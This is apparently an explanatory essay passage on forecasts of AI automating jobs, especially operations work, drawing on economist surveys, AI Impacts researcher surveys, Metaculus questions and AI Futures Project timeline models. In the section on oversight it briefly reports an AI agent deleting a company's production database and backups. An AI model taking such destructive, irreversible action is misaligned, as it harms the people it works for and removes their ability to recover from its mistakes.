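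Audits could preserve a few more jobs. Companies often forbid the person who writes a change from approving it, so that nobody can hide a mistake or a theft. A company could instead have one AI write changes and another vendor's AI approve them. But if the two AIs had learned from similar data, they might make the same mistakes, and an auditor might insist on approval by a person who answered to neither vendor.

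Customers' preferences probably matter less in operations than in most jobs. A patient may want a human nurse, but hardly anyone who buys shoes online knows or cares who restarted the database. Shoppers might want to speak to a person when their payment disappears, but that would save a job in customer service rather than operations. Restrepo doubts that a preference for human service would survive much better machines. Parents, for example, probably wouldn't keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it wasn't human. He treats such preferences as an extra cost that enough compute can overcome.

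A stronger reason not to give one system authority over everything is the damage it could do. PocketOS lost its production database and its backups because one agent had access to both. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links can make AI more dangerous even while they delay its benefits, because damage to one link can be very harmful. For instance, somebody could use an AI that was superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. A company might therefore let only people delete backups or switch off its agents, however good the agents were.

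These reasons would keep far fewer jobs than operations has now. One qualified person could be legally responsible for the systems of a hundred shops, and guarding the emergency switch wouldn't require an engineer for every incident.

Keeping people in jobs also becomes more expensive as machines improve. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The government starts to intervene after year 14 of their baseline AGI scenario, and wages then keep rising instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy loses almost everything it could have produced. Korinek and Suh expect some reserved jobs to disappear for similar reasons. For example, if AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, it might become hard to justify exposing people to human error in court.

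### What economists expect by 2050

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 members of the American public about how AI would affect the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. Respondents estimated how likely each of three descriptions of AI in 2030 was to come true, then forecast the economy both overall and assuming particular descriptions came true.

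In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance software engineering. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not employers have adopted it.

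These are the economists' forecasts. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% at the time of the survey.

| Scenario | Average probability | Participation in 2050 | Annual growth in labour productivity, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 59.2% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | Between the slow and rapid figures | 3.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 55.0% | 4.0% |

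Participation would therefore fall even with slow AI progress, mainly because the population is ageing. In the rapid scenario it would fall by another 4.2 percentage points, which Karger and colleagues convert to roughly 10 million jobs lost to AI.

The four groups gave these median forecasts for 2050:

| Group | GDP growth, overall | GDP growth, rapid scenario | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid scenario |
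|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

In the moderate scenario, growth falls between the overall and rapid figures. No group's median comes close to the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, or to a collapse in employment. Even after rapid progress, economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050 and a median household income of $100,000, compared with about $93,000 in their overall forecast. They do expect workers' share of economic output to fall from about 55% to 45%. Restrepo also predicts a fall, but toward zero.

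Economists explained their caution by pointing to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity, and to shortages of chips, energy and data centres. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that generative AI will assist with only 62% of working hours in 2050, two decades after it becomes able to do most tasks as cheaply as people. It is hard to see why so many companies would wait that long to replace a $40-an-hour engineer with $20 of compute, unless law or a lack of trust prevented them.

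The medians are also very uncertain. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% intervals are 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Knowing when general AI will arrive would therefore not settle how many people will still have jobs.

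Another reason for caution is that the final results include only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited. Two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers for experience and location, but people willing to spend a day forecasting the effects of AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The rapid scenario also falls short of general AI, since it requires AI to surpass people at most tasks, not all.

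### Have operations jobs started to disappear?

The clearest sign so far of AI's effect on employment is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), cited by Karger and colleagues, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. Older workers were much less affected.

AI may not be the whole cause. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but the decline was not strongly linked to their employers' adoption of generative AI. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the overall mix of occupations in the United States had barely changed. According to Davis (2026), wages in the most exposed sectors have not fallen, although employment there has lagged behind the rest of the economy.

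These studies group jobs by how exposed they are to AI, so they don't show whether operations jobs in particular are disappearing. Official job categories make this hard to find out. The international classification of occupations, last revised in 2008, puts systems administrators in the same broad group as software developers, and operations technicians in another with broadcasting technicians. Neither group has a separate entry for site reliability engineers. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast employment using these broad groups, so their forecasts don't distinguish operations from software development either.

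Even an exact count of operations engineers could mislead. When Netflix moved to the cloud, a count of its operations jobs would have shown a large fall, although its developers and Amazon's staff took over much of the work. To detect automation, we would need to know how many hours people in every job spend keeping systems running, and how many systems they look after. Wage data would also help. If AI were becoming a cheap substitute for engineers, their wages should start to fall towards the cost of the compute that could replace them, even if employers had not yet dismissed anyone.

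## When do AI researchers expect machines to do every task and every job?

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about full automation in four surveys since 2016, and the answers depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or jobs. In the latest survey, from December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance to machines doing every job by 2098.

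### Four surveys since 2016

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 it chose authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and almost all the questions were the same in both years, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 authors that year. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people responded.

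The 2024 survey used the same six venues. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 dates in this section come from a news report by Portfolio, a Hungarian business site. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and had 1,580 left after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

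| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of FAOL (every job) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Each question goes to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. In 2023, the HLMI date was based on answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL date on answers from 774.

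The expected date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Adding venues to the survey doesn't explain the shift, because in 2023 authors from the two original conferences and authors from the added venues gave dates about three months apart.

Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a school history essay, the average date came only one year closer. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their minds about the distant future far more than about the next few years.

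They also thought full automation might come much sooner than the 50% dates. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. The 2016 respondents had given HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. It didn't arrive, but we can infer little about their judgement from that, since they had given that outcome a 90% chance.

### From thousands of answers to one date

Each respondent gives three estimates. Half give the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three estimates to get a probability of HLMI by each year, then averages these probabilities across respondents. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

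Suppose only three researchers had answered, giving HLMI a 95%, 50% and 5% chance of arriving by 2047. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2047, although two of the three strongly disagree with it. Sceptics can also make the date much later. If a third of respondents think HLMI will never arrive, the rest have to average 75% before the overall average reaches 50%.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts. He found that the choice of curve fitted to the answers makes little difference to the overall result but can badly distort one person's answer. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%.

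How the respondents' forecasts are combined matters more. Adamczewski used the median, which is the middle respondent's probability, instead of the average. He also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

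Adamczewski's rerun of the averaging method gives 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116, a trivial difference here. Averaging also explains the implausible-looking 2843. If a fifth of respondents give FAOL no chance before some year, the average can't exceed 80% by then, even if everyone else is certain. The median avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are. However, Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was the better method, and chose it mainly for convenience.

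He was much more certain that summaries should show how far researchers disagree. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, the answers form one large cluster near zero and another near certainty, so an average of around 50% describes hardly anyone's opinion.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

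Researchers give later dates when AI Impacts asks how likely HLMI is by a given year than when it asks in what year HLMI will reach a given probability. In 2023, the combined answers of researchers asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups.

Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show the same effect without any curve fitting. These are the medians:

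| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, at the median, while those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the wording must account for most of the difference. Perhaps respondents who read "40 years" in a question take it as a hint that HLMI could reasonably take that long.

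### Why would jobs take longer than tasks?

In every survey, researchers have predicted full automation of labor (FAOL) between 56 and 104 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Several explanations for this gap don't fit the 2023 answers.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent could notice a contradiction between their own answers. This helps explain why the gap persists, but differences between the groups are unlikely to account for 69 years, because AI Impacts chose them at random and each had several hundred people. When Grace and colleagues split the FAOL respondents by where they had published, the two halves gave dates only about six years apart.

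The wording of the question doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap appears whether people were asked for years or for probabilities. Those asked for years put an even chance of FAOL 50 years later than an even chance of HLMI. Those asked for probabilities gave FAOL only a 10% chance within 50 years, while others gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years.

AI Impacts told only the HLMI respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so FAOL respondents may have lowered their estimates to allow for wars and economic collapse. But to turn a 50% chance into a 10% chance, they would have to think that such a disaster was at least 80% likely to prevent full automation for half a century, and few of them can have been that pessimistic.

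The order of the questions may better explain the gap. Before respondents are asked about FAOL, they estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated, and say when that will happen. They have therefore just thought about a job they think is especially hard to automate when they make their forecast for all jobs. Respondents asked about HLMI don't answer these questions first.

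Other answers fit this explanation. In 2023, researchers expected the automation of surgeons and AI researchers to come after HLMI, although HLMI means machines that can do every task, including those in surgery and AI research. They also expected HLMI to come before AI could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, which is a single task. Researchers therefore seem to give later dates whenever they picture something specific and difficult, whether or not it is a job.

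If so, the HLMI date may be too early by the researchers' own standards, because "every task" didn't make them think of the hard tasks. But picturing a specific job could also mislead them. They most often named computing and mathematics occupations as among the last to be automated, with 91 mentions, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Computing and mathematics is roughly their own field, and Murphy warned that people in every profession overestimate how hard they are to replace. The category also includes systems administrators, so some respondents may have had a job like the shop engineer's in mind. AI Impacts could test the effect of order by asking some people the HLMI question after the questions about jobs.

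Respondents may also have read FAOL as a question about adoption despite the instructions, as Grace and colleagues suggested in their preprint. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a professional summary of forecasts, makes this mistake when it describes full automation of labor as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". A researcher hurrying through a survey could certainly make it too.

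Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. To the extent that HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event, they call the gap a framing effect. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors still found the size of the gap unclear in 2024. Adamczewski argues for one combined forecast, partly because he found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. This makes researchers seem to expect full automation sooner than their answers as a whole imply.

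Combining the forecasts is a sensible way to avoid choosing whichever date one likes, but if one of the questions misled people, averaging the two only halves the error. A third piece of evidence from AI Impacts favours the earlier date. It asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need another 15 at the same pace. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, or 2042. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many areas of AI have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

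For operations work, it matters which mistake respondents made. If they forgot about robots when they answered the HLMI question, their HLMI date is a forecast for cognitive work, which is close to a forecast for general AI, and the shop's engineer should take it more seriously than the FAOL date. If they had robots in mind, machines could probably do the cognitive part of her job before HLMI.

### Milestones close to operations work

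A few of the 39 shorter-term tasks in AI Impacts' 2023 survey involve building or repairing software, but AI Impacts has never asked when machines could run a production system. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, if it chose to. The machine must then work without further human input.

| Milestone | Year of 50% chance, forecast in 2023 | Met by late 2026? |
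|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | By 2028 | Probably |
| Fine-tune an open language model so that it does better on a benchmark | By 2028 | Almost certainly |
| Find and patch a security flaw in open-source software with over 100,000 users | By 2033 | Probably |
| Run a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | After 2033 | Not in the best test |
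| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | After 2047 | No |

The verdicts in the last column are inferences from evidence that researchers and companies gathered for other purposes. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies already use AI to generate and filter training data and to supply the reward signal, the score a model learns from during later training. Improving an open model on one benchmark is a smaller job than those tasks.

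AI can very likely build the payment website too, since Claude now writes more than 90% of Anthropic's new code, though people there still direct much of the work. Genewein and colleagues cited AI runs that drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in Linux, which has far more than 100,000 users. An AI would meet the security milestone if it also found one of those vulnerabilities without help.

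AI has done worse at writing research papers. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, both of the agents' papers received clear rejections, though the date in that forecast is still years away.

So for software tasks, the researchers' forecasts now look about right or too cautious. They may not be too cautious about everything. Of 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and the later surveys, 15 had later forecast dates by 2022 and 2023, so researchers had come to think their earlier forecasts were too optimistic.

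The payment milestone also shows how little of operations work these tasks cover. An AI could meet it by building the shop's checkout with a discount-code feature that never closes its database connections. Somebody would still have to notice when those open connections stopped payments on Friday evening.

### Who answered, and who didn't

The AI Impacts surveys had response rates of 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. If people who expect rapid progress are more likely to respond, the surveys' dates will be earlier than those researchers as a whole would give.

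AI Impacts tries to prevent this by telling people only that the survey concerns "the future of AI progress". In 2023 it also offered each person $50, after a trial found that payment substantially increased the number of responses. About 95% of those who began that survey finished it, so hardly anyone quit because of the questions. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when something like HLMI would arrive, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

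Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to answer than average, but citation counts had no significant effect on the HLMI dates people predicted. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others, so this imbalance probably makes the published date slightly later than it would be with a representative sample.

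These checks are better than those most surveys attempt, but they compare people's careers rather than their opinions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part and that some people refuse because of their views, but argues that both groups are small. The checks also come from 2023, when the response rate was one and a half times the 2024 rate.

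A more specific complaint is that the surveys miss researchers at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the 2024 survey thinks this is probably true, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Researchers at these companies seem to hold different views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that most Anthropic staff think AI will be able to do at least four fifths of their current work by 2030.

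Adding these people in proportion to their numbers might not change the average much. If they made up a tenth of all AI researchers, the surveys had missed all of them, and they were all certain of HLMI by 2042, including them would raise the average chance for 2042 from 50% to 55%. A stronger complaint is that their opinions should count for more because they have seen unreleased models. But they have also chosen to work at companies that are trying to build general AI, and many would profit from success, so it isn't clear how much more weight their opinions deserve.

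### Are AI researchers good at forecasting?

AI researchers' skill at building AI may not make them good at forecasting when it will be able to do something. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in other fields have often forecast badly, and they take the framing effects in their survey as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. The typical respondent in 2023 spent only about 16 minutes on the whole survey, while the economists and other forecasters in Karger and colleagues' study spent eight hours on theirs.

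Averaging many rough guesses can produce a good estimate because some people guess too high and others too low. This works only for errors that differ from person to person. If the order of the questions pushes everyone towards later dates, a larger sample will give the same wrong answer more precisely. This is why the 69-year gap remained even with 2,778 respondents.

AI Impacts replies that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated ones. It also says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. This is a fair defence of running the survey, but it doesn't justify plans that depend on 2042 or 2098 being accurate.

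### Answers from December 2024

The newest answers are also nearly two years old. Researchers gave them before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimates that model's 50% time horizon at about an hour, and Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more.

Researchers would probably give earlier dates today. The HLMI date moved five years closer in the 14 months between the last two surveys, and at that pace it would now be around 2033. But two surveys are too few to establish a trend, and if researchers could foresee that the next two years' news would bring their date forward, they should have brought it forward already. Repeated moves in one direction suggest either that progress kept surprising them or that they were slow to take account of it.

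### Shares of paid tasks

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences what share of the tasks that humans are paid to do could be automated. The median answer was about 20% at the time, 40% within five years and 60% within ten. Respondents gave an even chance of reaching 90% within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068).

They therefore expected the step from 90% to 99% to take another 25 years. Asking about a share of paid tasks prevents one hard-to-automate occupation from delaying the whole forecast. But it can also hide tasks that matter to a particular employer, since the last 1% might include deciding whether the shop should freeze its releases before Christmas.

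The forecast of 40% by 2023 is hard to check, because that would require listing all paid tasks and testing AI on each. The closest study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers only text-based tasks. It collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers of how well AI did over 6,000 of them. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 they will produce work that is just good enough 88% to 97% of the time on most such tasks.

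The 70% is an average success rate, so it doesn't show what share of tasks AI has automated. A model that always succeeds on seven tasks in ten and fails on the other three has the same average as one that succeeds seven times in ten on every task. An employer could hand those seven tasks to the first model, but would have to check all of the second model's work. Mertens and colleagues also chose only tasks that a language model could attempt, which leaves out most physical work.

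### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

The most recent poll of researchers is much smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to AI papers, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. Playtech's Romanian news article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk") reports that about 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible.

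In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away. But 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% held both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may not have compared their answers.

Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, most of these figures would have a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points. The respondents may also have been unusually worried about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of them wanted companies to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, only 34% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. This comparison doesn't prove that the sample was skewed, because the questions were different and a series of accidents involving AI agents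 in 2026 may have changed people's minds.

The definition explains much of the difference in dates. Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it first learned. This definition didn't require the system to do every task, do physical work or cost less than a person. A researcher could therefore tell Cybernews that AGI already exists and tell AI Impacts that HLMI is decades away without contradicting themselves.

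## What do forecasters, AI companies and their staff expect?

AI Impacts' newest answers are from December 2024, but several groups have published forecasts in 2026. Some of these forecasters think AI may be able to do all office work by the end of 2027. Others think there is less than a 50% chance that such AI will exist by 2050.

### An 80% chance this century

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that beats a very good professional at 90% of the tasks in every desk job.

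The institute also asked when this would happen, if it did. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with very accurate forecasting records, also gave an 80% chance that it would happen, and their median year was 2047.

The forecast gives an even chance of AGI by 2050 only if the panel agrees this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. Including that possibility, the chance of AGI is 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

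Even these figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the products. Suppose there were only three experts:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 54% |

The medians of the middle columns, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the median expert puts the chance by 2050 at 50%. To get the right figure, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

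The answer also depends on when the panel agrees that AGI has arrived. If AGI arrived in 2045 but half the panel disputed it for three years, the answer would be 2048. The institute doesn't sell AI, though its panel includes AI industry leaders as well as economists and policy researchers.

### Two questions on Metaculus

On the forecasting site Metaculus, members of the public predict when AI will pass particular sets of tests. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI system (about 1,900).

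To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. It also has to solve word puzzles that depend on common sense, do well on the maths section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, from less than 100 hours of play. For the stronger question, a system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, score highly on exam questions in many subjects and on programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a model car.

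Neither set of tests includes a job, so a system could pass all of them and still be unable to forecast the online shop's Christmas trade or look after its servers for a month. The model car task requires a robot's hands, but the shop engineer's job involves hardly any manual work, so AI might do the cognitive part of her job before it passes the stronger test. A date can also slip because nobody bothers to run one of the tests, such as teaching a leading model an old video game.

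According to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, forecasts based on tests like these have shortened from about 50 years to about five, even when the tests include robotics. Language models drafted most of the report, with researchers directing and checking them.

### Three ways to date an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a series of milestones. The earliest is the automated coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

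The project's model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train AI with improvements in how well developers use that power. The forecasters estimate how fast effective compute will grow and how much of it an automated coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the amount needed in three ways.

Forecasters can extrapolate METR's time horizons to the length of task an automated coder could do, but nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough.

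Their preferred method uses how much AI speeds up software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that engineers at AI companies now work twice as fast with AI, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

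The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in that study. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. With his other estimates unchanged, the dates are:

| Speed-up today | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
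| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

The last method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. They expect revenue growth to slow, partly because it also depends on things besides AI ability, such as how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

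All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw the results of a simplified speed-up model before setting his own numbers.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August the group's dates moved slightly earlier again. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He set both figures below the model's output, which he thought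 was too confident.

These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. If someone gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2028 on that assumption, but also sees a 40% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out by then, their overall forecast is 30% (60% of 50%).

### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

In November, METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration it had found at Anthropic. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the model had estimated less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

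Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This roughly means that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give chances ranging from 35% to 65% that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

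They calculated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", or judgement about experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
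| Use only runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on data about one company, much of it reported by the company or its staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

The February date may also be unreliable. The model gave less than a 4% chance to an event that then happened, so it may be wrong, and if it is, the few runs that matched the event are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted dates were later. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

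Other people who read METR's report were more cautious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the report, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

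The AI Futures Project also campaigns for a pause or slowdown in AI development. A date in 2027 makes that case more urgent, which gives its forecasters a reason to favour early dates, though they may equally be campaigning because they believe the dates.

### From automated research to all other work

An AI that could do all AI research might not be able to run the shop's servers. It could gain that ability quickly only by improving itself or its successors until they could do everything else.

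In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues report that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will by mid-2028 complete AI research projects that take people months. This roughly agrees with METR's trend. A three-month project is about 500 working hours, and a 16-hour time horizon in May 2026 that doubled every four months would reach 500 hours around the start of 2028. But the AI would then finish such a project only half the time.

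If AI took over all AI research, whether progress then accelerated would depend on r, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the amount of research being done, but new ideas also become harder to find. If r is above 1, the first effect is stronger and each advance brings the next one sooner, while below 1 progress gradually fades. Estimates for three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast as today about 18 months after it took over all the research, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

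A lack of computing power might prevent such an explosion. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the models they are meant to improve, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't cause one. Chan and colleagues don't know whether experiments have to grow this way. The 22 authors include senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which would benefit if investors believed the paper, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They ask governments to prepare for an explosion without assuming that one will happen.

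Naam thinks forecasts of this kind start from horizons that are too long. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real research tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The original *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated horizons on real tasks by more than a hundredfold.

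Exponential growth can close even a large gap fairly soon. A hundredfold gap takes about seven doublings to close, or 28 months if each doubling takes four months. But Naam points out that between June and October, OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If horizons on real work double every seven months, closing the gap would take about four years.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a smaller gap, with horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies a half to a third as long as METR's. It finds no sign that the gap is growing quickly. Part of the disagreement with Naam may come from the success rate, since Redwood's main comparison uses 50% and Naam's uses 80%. An agent that usually succeeds but often makes small mistakes would look much better at 50%.

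### Anthropic's staff and American workers

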